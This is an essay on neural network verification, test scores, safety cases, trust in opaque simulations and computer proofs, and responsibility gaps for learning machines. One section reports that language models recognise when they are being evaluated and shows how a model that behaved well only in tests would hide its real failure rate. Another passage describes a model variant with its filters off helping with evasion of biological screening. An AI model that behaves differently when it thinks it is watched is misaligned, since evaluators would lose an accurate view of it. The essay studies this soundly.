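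(x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1

A computer can carry such lines through a large network quickly, but they are only approximations. At x = 0, each line allows a value of 0.5 although the unit gives 0. Over many layers these errors can add up until the bound is useless, and the program then has to split the problem after all. Singh and colleagues describe a trade-off between loose bounds that are quick to compute and precise bounds that take more computation. A verifier that uses only bounds is sound but must sometimes return "don't know".

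### The cost of splitting

Each unit of this kind is either on or off, so a network with n of them may have 2ⁿ cases. The ACAS Xu networks have 300 units each, which allows about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases. Verifiers can skip most of these. Many cases cannot occur, just as no input turns on both units in the small network, and a unit that stays on for every input under consideration does not need to be split into two cases.

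*Reluplex* (2017), which describes an early verifier built by Guy Katz and colleagues, proves that this verification problem is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check whether a given input breaks the property by running the network. But no method can quickly find such an input, or rule one out, for every network unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. The problem is hard because networks can encode logic puzzles. Researchers can build a network whose output reaches 1 only when its inputs solve a given puzzle, so a verifier that was fast on every network would also be fast on every such puzzle.

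Like the result on the halting problem, this result concerns all possible cases, so it does not show that any particular network is hard to verify. When researchers first checked the ACAS Xu networks, the proofs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In July 2026, three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems in a competition that allowed less than two minutes per problem.

### How far the proofs reach

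*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) reports the competition's results. The main track had 3,373 problems, each made up of a network, a property and a time limit. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with splitting. It settled 3,164 problems (94%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample, an input that breaks the property, in the other 1,182. The table shows its results on five groups of problems.

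| Task of the networks | Parameters per network | Problems | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding aircraft collisions (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Classifying sentences | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 |
| Labelling photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Labelling photographs (small transformers) | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 |
| Recognising traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 |

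The number of parameters, which are mostly weights, is a poor guide to difficulty. The tool settled every problem for the largest network but only 62% of those for the transformers, which are about 2,000 times smaller. Transformers use more complicated operations than the units in the small example. Chatbots are also built on transformers, but the ones in the competition had only two or three layers and labelled about 60% of ordinary photographs correctly. The tool did not prove the property for any of the 45 traffic-sign problems, but in 36 of them it found altered images that broke it.

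Current methods are much further from being able to verify language models. Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues, in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, note that these models can have hundreds of billions of parameters, over a thousand times as many as the largest network in the competition. They add that it is harder to decide what to prove about a system that generates text. An image classifier should keep the same label when the image changes slightly, but two differently worded answers to a question may both be good.

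Engineers can make proofs easier by using a verifier during training and adjusting the network's weights to improve the provable bounds as well as the answers. This often lowers accuracy. One network from the competition, trained to tolerate changes of two brightness levels, labels 83.5% of test photographs correctly, and a verifier can prove that its labels for 66.0% are both correct and robust. For a similar network trained to tolerate changes of eight levels, the figures fall to 57.2% and 35.5%.

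The verifiers can also be wrong. The competition gives ten points for a correct answer and takes away 150 for a wrong one, and eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner had one such answer, while a new tool called Agate had 955 after a late bug in the code that writes out its counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its developers made in two months using Anthropic's Claude, came second and had none.

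The organisers can expose a false counterexample by running the network on it, but a false proof is harder to catch. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 of the transformer problems, 77 more than the winner. The people who designed these problems had removed most of those with known counterexamples, so the results cannot show whether ACT's additional proofs were correct. The competition now includes some problems with hidden counterexamples to catch such errors. In the long run, the organisers want tools to write out proofs that a separate program can check, as Lean does for mathematics.

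A correct proof may apply to a slightly different network from the one in use. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that verifiers may treat a network's numbers as exact, while the deployed program rounds them. This rounding can change which label the network chooses when two are nearly tied.

### From input numbers to metres

People want to know whether a car will stay on the road, but a verifier can only prove facts about the numbers that enter and leave a network. *Vehicle*, by Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, uses the term "embedding gap" for the difficulty of connecting those facts to what the car will do.

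Daggitt and colleagues use the example of a car on a straight road six metres wide, in a varying crosswind. A sensor measures how far the car is from the centre line. A small network takes the current reading x and the previous reading y, and outputs c, a change to the car's sideways velocity. The researchers want to prove that the car never leaves the road if the wind speed shifts by at most 1 per unit of time and the sensor is never wrong by more than 0.25 metres.

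The proof has three parts. An ordinary mathematical proof, without any network in it, shows that the car stays on the road if its controller obeys a certain rule. Whenever both readings are within 3.25 metres of the centre, the controller must ensure that

−1.25 < c + 2x − y < 1.25

The limit of 3.25 is half the width of the road plus the largest sensor error. The expression 2x − y is the current reading plus the latest change, x + (x − y), so it estimates where the car will be one step later if its motion does not change. The rule therefore requires the controller to steer the car back towards the middle.

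The next part translates the rule, because the network does not receive metres. Software first converts each reading from the range −4 to 4 into a number between 0 and 1, by adding 4 and dividing by 8. If x′ and y′ are the converted readings, the limits of ±3.25 become 0.09375 and 0.90625, and the rule becomes

2.75 < c + 16x′ − 8y′ < 5.25

Finally, a verifier proves that the trained network obeys the translated rule.

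Someone who saw only the second formula could hardly guess that it was about a road. If an engineer had made a mistake in the conversion, the verifier might still have produced a valid proof of the wrong rule. Daggitt and colleagues' tool reduces this risk because people write the rule once, in metres, and the tool derives the other version.

The method works because a simple formula connects metres to the network's inputs. There is no such formula for "a pedestrian is 20 metres ahead" when the inputs are the brightness of pixels.

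The competition's sentence classifiers show how researchers manage without one. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network classifies the list. The researchers reword a sentence in several ways, find the smallest box that contains all the resulting lists, and use a verifier to try to prove that the network gives the right label everywhere in the box. But a rewording they didn't think of may fall outside the box, and the proof does not cover the language model that produced the numbers.

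Singh and colleagues also examine why a property holds, using a method that shows which features of an image a robustness proof depends on. For networks trained in the standard way, the proofs depended partly on features that make no sense to people. The proofs still hold for the images they cover, but this is a reason not to expect the networks to behave well on others.

### What a test score leaves out

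For language models and most other large networks, nearly all the evidence comes from tests. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an agreed way of scoring the answers. The tasks are rarely a random sample of actual use, so the bound on failure rates from random testing seldom applies.

A high average can hide a serious weakness. Suppose a benchmark for the skin classifier has 950 photographs of light skin and 50 of dark skin. If the network is right on 98% of the light-skin photographs and 60% of the dark-skin ones, its overall score is still 96%.

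A score can also stay the same while the network becomes much less useful. Suppose a network detects 90% of melanomas and wrongly flags 10% of harmless moles, so its accuracy is 90% however common melanomas are. In a benchmark of 1,000 photographs, half of them melanomas, it flags 450 melanomas and 50 harmless moles, so 90% of its warnings are correct. In a clinic where only ten moles in 1,000 are melanomas, it flags nine melanomas and 99 harmless moles, so only 8% of its warnings are correct.

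The test material may also have been in a model's training data, in which case a good score may partly reflect memorization. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on turning known software flaws into working attacks, the model scored 100% on a benchmark called ExploitBench, where its predecessor had scored 78.5%. Because the model might have been trained on material about older flaws, OpenAI built another version of the benchmark from flaws of the previous three months. A perfect score also cannot show how much more a model could do.

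### Changes after release

A test result applies to one version of a network under one set of conditions, and both may change. A hospital may buy new cameras or begin to treat patients from another region. The same network then receives inputs unlike those in the tests, and errors may accumulate before anyone notices. Singh and colleagues recommend watching for such shifts while the network is in use. Experts can then examine samples of the new inputs, write new specifications for them and have the network repaired.

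Engineers usually repair a network by training it further. This may alter every weight, so training that improves the network on one kind of photograph may make it worse on another. By contrast, programmers who correct one part of a well-structured program can often tell which other parts the change affects, and concentrate their tests there. Dolcetti and colleagues note that engineers need to verify a network only once, provided it does not change. Researchers are developing ways to reuse parts of an old proof when verifying a similar network.

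Test results can become outdated within days, even when the network stays the same. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of several variants of one OpenAI model that differed only in their safeguards. An early variant, with its separate filters for dangerous biology switched off, rarely refused requests for help with evading biological screening. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused all such requests. The variants with full safeguards had refused throughout. Reading only the first result or only the last would give a wrong idea of how the model behaves without its filters.

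### Models that recognise a test

Testing relies on a system behaving the same way in tests as in use. Volkswagen's diesel cars behaved differently because people had written software to detect emissions tests, but a language model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 could often do this. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026), quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra recognised it was being evaluated.

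Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real tasks, but recognises 80% of tests as tests and always behaves well in those. Testers will see misbehaviour in only 0.2% of their tests. Running a million more tests would measure the 0.2% more precisely but would not bring the estimate closer to 1%.

A model can recognise a test without behaving differently because of it, so these reports don't show that the test results are wrong. They do mean that testers need separate evidence that the model would behave the same way in real use. In September OpenAI added a note to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), explaining that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings" and advising readers to consider the results together with the remaining failures, the signs of test recognition and the limits of monitoring.

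### Safety cases

A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Operators of nuclear plants and railways have long had to produce safety cases. The argument starts with a main claim, such as "this detector will not miss pedestrians too often", and divides it into smaller claims until each is narrow enough to support with a proof, a test result or a record of how people built the system. Readers can then see which claims have weak support.

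Some simple arithmetic shows why this matters. Suppose tests show that a pedestrian detector fails at most 0.1% of the time in conditions like those tested, and that 1% of real encounters happen in other conditions. With no evidence about those, a cautious engineer assumes that the detector always fails there. The limit on the overall failure rate is then

0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 100% ≈ 1.1%

The untested conditions account for about nine tenths of this figure, so more testing in familiar conditions would barely reduce it. A monitor that recognised 90% of the unfamiliar encounters and made the car slow down safely would reduce it to about 0.2%. But the engineer would then need evidence that the monitor works and that no more than 1% of encounters are unfamiliar.

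In 2022, Markus Borg and colleagues published a complete safety case for the pedestrian detector in SMIRK, an emergency braking system that runs in a driving simulator. When SMIRK's radar detects an object on a collision course, a neural network uses the camera image to classify the object as a pedestrian or not. Nobody specified what a pedestrian looks like. The safety case instead sets limits on how often the network may miss a pedestrian or mistake something else for one, and it applies only to a deliberately narrow set of driving conditions. Its evidence includes test results and records of how the researchers collected the training images. A separate monitor rejects images that differ too much from the training data.

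Borg and colleagues released the system and the safety case together, so outsiders can challenge any step, but the argument covers only simulated roads. To extend it, engineers would have to validate the simulator by showing that its pedestrians resemble real ones closely enough for the test results to apply to real roads. They would also have to review the evidence every time they retrained the network.

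## Whether to trust a result when no one can follow the process

Nobody can check every step of a climate model or prove that a skin classifier is correct. Philosophers disagree about whether people can still be justified in believing the results of such systems, and above all about whether evidence that a system is reliable can substitute for following its process.

### Computational reliabilism

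Durán and Formanek think scientists can trust a result even when no one can follow the process that produced it. Their view, computational reliabilism, adapts a theory by the philosopher Alvin Goldman. He held in 1979 that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compared such a process to an espresso machine. A good cup from an unreliable machine is luck, but if the machine is reliable, the next cup will probably be good too. In the same way, scientists may believe a result because a reliable simulation produced it, even if they could never survey the steps.

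Goldman did not require people to know that the process behind a belief is reliable, but Durán and Formanek expect scientists to give reasons for thinking it is. They describe four sources of evidence: verification and validation, robustness (agreement between models built in different ways), the past successes and failures of the techniques involved, and expert judgement.

Durán and Formanek illustrate robustness with a 2010 study by Marco Ajelli and colleagues, who simulated an influenza-like epidemic in Italy with two models. One model represented individual people and their contacts. The other divided the population into areas linked by travel and assumed that people within an area mixed evenly. The two epidemics peaked at nearly the same time, but the second model's was 5 to 10% larger, which the researchers attributed to the even mixing. Durán and Formanek conclude that people are justified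 in believing what the models agree on, such as the timing. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because both models started from the same conditions, and if those were wrong, both could have put the peak in the wrong week.

Durán and Formanek rank verification and validation above expert judgement, which can be idiosyncratic. But they accept that climate scientists must rely mostly on experts, because they have little data for validation.

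The evidence must also come from reliable sources. For instance, a simulation of Schelling's segregation model is untrustworthy if the program that is supposed to scatter the squares at random does not. Durán and Formanek therefore require a chain of reliable processes, and admit that they cannot say where it ends.

### Reliable at which task

Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the view to machine learning. He groups the evidence into technical performance, scientific practice and the social processes by which a community accepts a method. He also argues that high accuracy is not enough.

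In 2016, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to distinguish people convicted of or wanted for crimes from people with no convictions. Its AUC was 0.954, which means that if someone picks one photograph at random from each group, the network ranks the pair correctly about 95% of the time. Durán takes the figure to mean that about 95% of the classifications were right, which is a different measure. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and retrained the network, its accuracy fell to 48%, so the original labels corresponded to some pattern in the photographs.

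Durán maintains that nobody is justified in believing that a person is a criminal on this basis, however accurate the network is. That is surely right, but it poses a problem for a theory that defines a reliable algorithm as one whose outputs are true most of the time. The theory can avoid the problem by specifying the task at which the algorithm is reliable. The network may be good at sorting photographs like these by their labels, but telling who is a criminal is a different task, since courts convict some innocent people and some guilty people are never caught. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines reliability relative to a particular task. It adds that reliability provides only "defeasible reasons" to use an output, meaning reasons that further evidence can override.

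### Whether simulations have earned trust

Tyler Burge argued that people are entitled to believe what others tell them unless they have a stronger reason not to. Without this default, children could not learn a language and scientists could not work together. Anouk Barberousse and Marion Vorms, and later Beisbart, drew on his argument to defend a similar, less demanding standard for trusting simulations.

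Symons and Alvarado (2019), in *Epistemic Entitlements and the Practice of Computer Simulation*, argue that trust in a simulation has to rest on empirical evidence, good engineering and established theory, and that we cannot trust it as we trust an expert. Alvarado (2020), in *Computer Simulations as Scientific Instruments*, gives the example of a hurricane warning. Someone who hears the forecast and leaves town is trusting the meteorologist, not the computer model. The meteorologist cannot trust the model in the same way, because experts are supposed to have checked it.

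Sound mathematics isn't enough to make a simulation trustworthy either, just as sound arithmetic isn't enough to make a person's calculations trustworthy. Programmers can make mistakes when they turn equations into code, and components that work separately may fail when combined. Alvarado thinks people must establish that simulations are reliable before trusting them, as they did with other instruments, and points to the long effort to show that Galileo's telescopes were reliable. Telescopes were easier to check, though, because people could point one at a distant ship and wait for the ship to reach port.

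A defender of computational reliabilism can reply that the view never involves trusting results by default. Its four sources of reliability overlap heavily with the grounds that Symons and Alvarado demand, and scientists do rely on instruments they don't fully understand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers it unclear whether Durán and Formanek's chain of reliable processes differs from the chain of entitlements that Symons and Alvarado criticise. The two seem to differ in one important way, because each link in the chain of reliable processes needs evidence and an entitlement does not.

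A harder objection, based on Alvarado's concern with how systems fail, is that a good record may not show how a system will fail. Suppose a mercury thermometer has been right every day for 50 years in London. Mercury freezes at about −39°C, so the thermometer would be useless in the coldest Siberian weather. No one could learn this from the London readings, but anyone who knows the properties of mercury could predict it. A climate model for 2100 is in a similar position, because it has to work in conditions for which it has no record. Computational reliabilism is much more convincing for forecasts of tomorrow's weather, where the record is long and the conditions are mostly familiar.

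Trained networks may not be comparable to either instruments or experts. Eamon Duede, a philosopher of science, argues that deep learning has features of both, but that what justifies believing an instrument or an expert is reliable cannot justify believing a network is. Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, notes a common view that scientists who depend on work they cannot check need to trust their colleagues, and that such trust is possible only between agents who can answer for what they do. On that view, scientists can rely on a network but cannot trust it, because they cannot hold it to account for a careless result.

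### Whether the problem is new

Frigg and Reiss argued in *The Philosophy of Simulation* (2009) that simulations raise "few if any new philosophical problems". They saw verification as a matter for mathematics. Validation, in their view, raises a question that scientists already face with models they can solve on paper and with experiments, such as testing a drug on mice to learn about people.

Winsberg argued that simulations need a new theory of knowledge because they start from theory, mix in many other ingredients and often cannot be compared with data. Frigg and Reiss found each of these features in older kinds of modelling. Winsberg replied that the combination of all three was new.

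Frigg and Reiss concede that a simulation's failure is harder to diagnose than that of a model with an exact solution. If such a model fails to match the data, and it was solved correctly, its assumptions must be at fault. If a simulation fails, the fault may lie in the assumptions, the calculation or both. Even success is hard to interpret, because two errors may have cancelled out, and then nobody knows whether the simulation will work elsewhere. Frigg and Reiss call this a new form of an old problem, which seems fair. It also means that scientists cannot deal with opacity just by applying what philosophers already knew about models.

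### Two proofs that were too long to check by hand

Mathematicians have faced the same difficulty with proofs that rely on computers. The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976. They supposed that some maps need five colours, and listed more than 1,000 arrangements of countries, at least one of which the smallest such map would have to contain. A computer then showed, in about 1,200 hours of calculation, that this map could not contain any of them.

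Thomas Tymoczko, who introduced the idea of surveyability, doubted that the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem was a proof in the traditional sense. Mathematicians believed the theorem partly because they trusted that a computer had worked properly, and that trust was based on experience, like trust in a laboratory instrument. He imagined a community on Mars that admires a brilliant mathematician called Simon and begins to accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. He thought that appealing to a computer has the same form, although people have better evidence that computers are reliable.

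Paul Teller answered in 1980 that Tymoczko had confused what a proof is with how people check one. Whether an argument establishes its conclusion does not depend on who can read it. People need to survey a proof only to find out whether it is correct, and a computer gives them another way to do that, as pencil and paper once did. Teller is right about what a proof is, but Tymoczko's point about belief still holds, because a mathematician who has not surveyed the argument needs some other reason to think it is correct.

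The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, shows how much stronger the reason to trust such a result can now be. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof on November 20, 2026, having found it with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Lean's community certified it the next day after several independent checks, as its *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains. A 76,000-line version followed on November 25, and Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that computer checks confirmed it too. A person reading one line every ten seconds, eight hours a day,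 would need about 16 years for the long version and less than four weeks for the short one.

Nobody had to read either version to know that the theorem is true. Checking a claim can be far easier than finding it. Finding two numbers that multiply to give 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone told that they are 83 and 97 can confirm it with one multiplication, regardless of where the answer came from. A Lean proof breaks an argument into steps that are just as easy to check. Each applies a fixed rule to statements already established, such as deriving B from "A" and "if A, then B". The checker tests one step at a time and rejects the proof if any step breaks the rules. A longer proof takes more computing time, but it does not need a more complicated checker.

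Readers of Appel and Haken's proof of the four color theorem had to trust programs written for that theorem alone. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a proof of the theorem that a general proof checker could verify, so readers could rely on a small program that many others had already examined. To trust a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, readers would also need to confirm that the statement in Lean means what mathematicians intend, and check what assumptions the proof uses.

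A climate forecast has no such checker, because it does not follow from agreed premises by fixed rules. A computer could confirm every addition in a simulation of the year 2100, and the forecast would still be wrong if the cloud formulas were wrong. Likewise, a checker could confirm that a network's weights turn a certain photograph into the answer "melanoma", but not that the mole is a melanoma. A biopsy can settle that, but only for the mole tested. Meteorologists find out within a day whether they were right about tomorrow's rain, so they can build up a record over many forecasts. A forecast of sea level in 2100 cannot be checked this way until that year.

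### Suggestions that people can test

Opacity matters less if a machine only suggests an idea and people then test it by other means. Philosophers of science have long distinguished between how someone arrives at a hypothesis and what justifies believing it. A chemist may get an idea from a dream, and nobody needs to examine the dream if experiments support the idea. Duede's *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2023) applies this distinction to neural networks.

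One of his cases comes from knot theory. In 2021, mathematicians working with DeepMind trained a network to predict an algebraic property of a knot, its signature, from measurements of the knot's geometry. The network did much better than chance, which suggested a previously unknown connection. The researchers used an attribution method to find which measurements mattered most, and three stood out. The mathematicians then guessed a formula, found knots for which it failed, corrected it and proved the corrected version. The theorem depends only on the proof, so a flaw in the network would not affect it.

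In a similar case from medicine, researchers early in the COVID-19 pandemic used software from the company BenevolentAI to look for existing drugs that might help, and the search turned up baricitinib, an arthritis drug. Durán asks what justified the researchers in believing this output. By 2022, the results of the British RECOVERY trial were a better reason to use the drug than anything inside the software. The trial randomly assigned 8,156 hospital patients to receive baricitinib or not, and 12% of those who received it died within 28 days, compared with 14% of the others.

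This defence applies only when someone carries out the test. A doctor who acts directly on a network's diagnosis is not treating it as a hypothesis. A network also influences which ideas people fund, and a trial of baricitinib cannot reveal a better drug that the software ranked too low.

### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

The ethicist Alex John London defends opaque tools even where doctors act on them directly. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), he points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and are still unsure why lithium stabilises mood. Doctors accept such treatments because careful studies show that they work. London thinks doctors should judge diagnostic systems the same way, and not reject an accurate one because nobody can explain it.

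Plausible explanations have misled doctors. In the 1980s, many gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, on the theory that irregular heartbeats can kill. When researchers compared two of these drugs with a placebo, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, against 26 of 743 on the placebo.

But these examples support randomised trials, and developers often test a diagnostic network only on old records. Rich Caruana and colleagues described in 2015 how researchers in the 1990s trained several systems to predict which pneumonia patients would die. One system, whose rules people could read, had learned that asthma lowers the risk. Asthmatic patients had survived more often, but only because hospitals gave them intensive care. The prediction was accurate for the old records, but a hospital that used it to send asthmatic patients home might have killed some of them.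 The researchers decided not to use the most accurate system, a neural network, because it could have learned similar rules that they would never find.

A trial in which some doctors used the network and others did not could have exposed the danger. So London's argument works well for systems that have passed such trials. But unlike a lithium tablet, a network or the images it receives may change after the trial, which would make the trial weaker evidence.

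### Reliable results that nobody understands

Even if a network passes every test, physicists might still feel that they had missed the point of their work. Krenn and Champion (2026) report that AI programs have designed physics experiments that no human physicist could find, including very sensitive detectors for gravitational waves. Other designs have already worked in laboratories. They believe that such designs must contain new ideas people could learn from, but find the designs extremely hard to understand.

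Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) summarises an excerpt from a book by the journalist Grace Huckins, in which Mario Krenn predicts that computers will probably soon produce solutions in physics that physicists can no longer understand. He calls this the "dystopia of future science" and considers it unacceptable, because he sees the goal of physics as understanding everything from first principles. But he thinks new tools, perhaps based on AI, could break such solutions into manageable pieces.

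People who can't follow the process could lose more than satisfaction, because someone who knows why a prediction works has a better chance of recognising the questions it cannot answer. Durán mentions Ptolemy's model of the planets, which was accurate but badly wrong about how they move. Astronomers used it to predict positions in the sky for some 1,400 years. It also implied that Venus, seen from Earth, could never look nearly full, and in 1610 Galileo's telescope showed that it could. The long record of correct positions had not revealed this error.

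One experiment suggests that people can learn at least some of what a network has learned. AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, learned by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2025), Lisa Schut, Been Kim and colleagues searched AlphaZero's internal activity for patterns that might represent chess concepts. They kept only those that were uncommon in human play and that they could teach to another network through examples.

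Four top grandmasters then solved chess puzzles that illustrated the concepts, studied the moves AlphaZero would have played in them, and solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers did not explain the concepts in words. All four grandmasters did better on the new puzzles than on the first set.

Only four players took part, and all of them saw AlphaZero's moves, so nobody can tell how much they would have improved through practice alone. If each score had been equally likely to rise or fall, all four would have risen one time in 16. The players' comments suggested that they understood some of the ideas behind the moves, but according to Newsroom America's summary, it is difficult to judge how completely.

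The method may also be hard to use outside chess, because science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles. And a physicist has to be able to explain a result to other physicists, whereas a grandmaster can win with a move that is hard to put into words.

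## Moral responsibility when no one could foresee the act

When an opaque machine injures someone, people want to know whom to blame. Philosophers usually set two conditions for blaming a person. The control condition requires that the person could have chosen and acted differently. The knowledge condition requires that they knew, or should have known, what they were doing and what might result. A driver who injures someone during a first, unexpected seizure does not deserve blame, because the driver could not control the car. A nurse who harms a patient by giving the wrong drug from a bottle mislabelled at the factory does not deserve blame either, because the nurse neither knew nor should have known that the drug was wrong.

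Opacity mainly threatens the knowledge condition for moral responsibility, but it can also threaten the control condition, since it is hard to steer a machine without knowing what it will do next.

### Matthias's argument

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argued that learning machines cause some harms for which nobody can fairly be blamed. In his example, someone who uses a candle properly and burns down their house is responsible, because everyone knows what a candle does. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because people don't expect candles to explode. With a complicated machine, people learn what to expect from the operating manual. By specifying what the machine will do, the manual transfers control from the maker to the user. No manual can specify this for a machine that changes its own rules while people are using it.

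His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it.
2. A person has enough control over a machine only if they can predict its behaviour.
3. The makers and operators of learning machines cannot, even in principle, predict how those machines will behave.
4. So no one is responsible for what learning machines do.

The conclusion also depends on there being no other candidate, such as the machine itself. Matthias supports it with four examples:

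- A vehicle on Mars stores images of the ground it has crossed, along with how difficult each stretch was. It uses them to choose a route and falls into a hole. The operator did not steer it there, and the programmer could not have known what it would learn on Mars.
- A lift in an office tower adapts to the traffic in the building and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. He misses a meeting, which costs a lot of money.
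- A program that looks for lung cancer in rural areas without a senior pathologist tells a healthy patient that they have cancer.
- An advanced version of Sony's robot dog AIBO discovers that galloping saves battery power, and runs into a small child.

The cancer program is a poor example of unpredictability. Its designers made it err towards false alarms because missing a cancer is worse, so they foresaw this kind of mistake and chose to accept it. If they are blameless, it is because the choice was reasonable.

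Matthias thinks society could refuse to use learning machines, but that this is unrealistic because simpler machines cannot do the same work. He also accepts, in a footnote, that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without properly warning buyers of the dangers. He calls this "a different point", but it is hard to separate from his argument, because a manufacturer who can warn of a danger already knows something about what the machine may do.

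### Knowing the risk without knowing the act

People can control a risk without predicting exactly what will happen, so the premise that control requires prediction is weak. An owner who lets an aggressive dog run loose in a playground cannot predict which child it will bite, or whether it will bite at all. But the owner can foresee that it might bite someone, and can keep it on a lead. If it bites a child, people blame the owner for letting it loose, and not knowing exactly when it would bite is no excuse.

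Philosophers use a similar argument, called tracing, for drunk drivers. A driver may be too drunk to control the car by the time of the crash, but the blame traces back to the earlier decision to drink before driving, when the driver had both control and knowledge.

Matthias anticipated part of this reply. He concedes that people can make statistical predictions about learning machines, for instance that 97% of lifts will work within 1% of their best performance. But he says such predictions do not rule out errors, and so do not help settle who is responsible.

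Blame does not require a guarantee, though. Suppose a company sells 50,000 galloping robot dogs, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of injuring a child in a year. The company should expect about five injuries a year. If the risks are independent, the chance that no child is hurt is

(1 − 1/10,000)⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7%

The company can be almost certain that some child will be hurt, even though it cannot predict in which home. If a speed limiter would have prevented most of the injuries at little cost, the company is to blame for leaving it out.

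This answers Matthias wherever people had reason to expect that kind of harm and could have taken reasonable precautions. But a foreseeable injury is not always someone's fault. If the company had fitted the limiter, padded the robot and warned parents, a child might still get hurt, just as children get hurt on well-made bicycles.

It is harder to assign blame for a kind of harm that nobody had reason to expect. Around 1930, chemists introduced chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants because the gases were neither poisonous nor flammable. Only in 1974 did Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland publish the theory that these gases could destroy the ozone layer. It would be unfair to blame the original chemists for that damage, although they controlled what they made. A learning machine could also do harm that no reasonable investigation would have predicted. But this excuse does not last long, because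 once one developer has reported a new kind of harm, the others have reason to expect it.

Whether a harm was foreseeable depends largely on how broadly one describes it. "Something may go wrong" is foreseeable for every machine, so this description would make developers guilty of almost anything. "The agent will break into this website on this date" is almost never foreseeable. A sensible description lies between these two and is specific enough for people to know which precautions to take. One example is "an agent with internet access may get around a barrier that stops it from finishing its task".

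Opacity does give Matthias's argument some support here. People have thousands of years of experience with dogs, while the developers of a new network may not know which kinds of harm to consider. But developers usually know that they lack this knowledge, so their ignorance is a weak excuse, as it would be for someone who released an unfamiliar animal in a playground.

### Four kinds of gap

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish four forms of responsibility, one of which is blame. Each can be missing for different reasons.

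| Gap | What is missing | Contribution of opacity | Other causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone whom others can fairly blame | Makes harm harder to foresee and prevent | Many people who each play a small part |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their actions to one another | Leaves users and designers unable to explain an output | Trade secrets and long chains of decisions |
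| Public accountability | Public bodies that can explain their decisions to citizens | Makes some decisions hard for anyone to explain | Outsourcing, and officials' discretion passing to programmers |
| Active responsibility | People who recognise a duty to prevent harm and act on it | Little | Unclear roles, poor training and pressure from superiors |

The culpability gap would often remain even if everyone understood the machine perfectly, so opacity is not its only cause. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a car whose driver shares control with an automated system. One company makes the car, another supplies the digital systems and a third the machine learning, which may draw on data from other drivers. Public agencies set the standards, regulate traffic and license drivers. After a crash, each of these parties may have a legitimate excuse. Political theorists call this the problem of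 many hands, and it was known in bureaucracies and corporations long before machine learning.

The moral accountability gap depends most directly on opacity. A doctor who relies on a neural network for a diagnosis may be unable to tell the patient why the network produced it, and the network's designers may be unable to explain it either.

Public accountability can fail even when the software is simple. Officials who dealt with citizens in person used to have discretion over many cases. Much of that discretion now lies with the people who turn laws into software, whom the public rarely sees. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's research on welfare systems in some US states, where private contractors could not or would not explain failures in their software.

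The active responsibility gap concerns what people do before any harm occurs. A manager may sincerely believe that minimising a product's harm to its users is not her job. Soldiers may know the laws of war and still misuse a new weapon because they have had too little training or are under pressure from their superiors. Such failures can be grounds for blame. If an engineer should have noticed a danger and did not bother to look, that gap in active responsibility makes the engineer culpable. The four gaps are therefore not independent, and finding one may close another.

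### Replies to the argument

Some philosophers deny that learning machines create a responsibility gap. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard argues that responsibility is a flexible set of practices that people can extend to machines themselves. People respond to harmful behaviour in ways such as demanding reasons, imposing sanctions and trying to change how someone acts in future. They can do some of this with a machine, for example by correcting it. But retraining a robot dog that has hurt a child is not much like blaming it. The parents may want someone to understand that the injury was wrong, and there is no reason to think the robot can.

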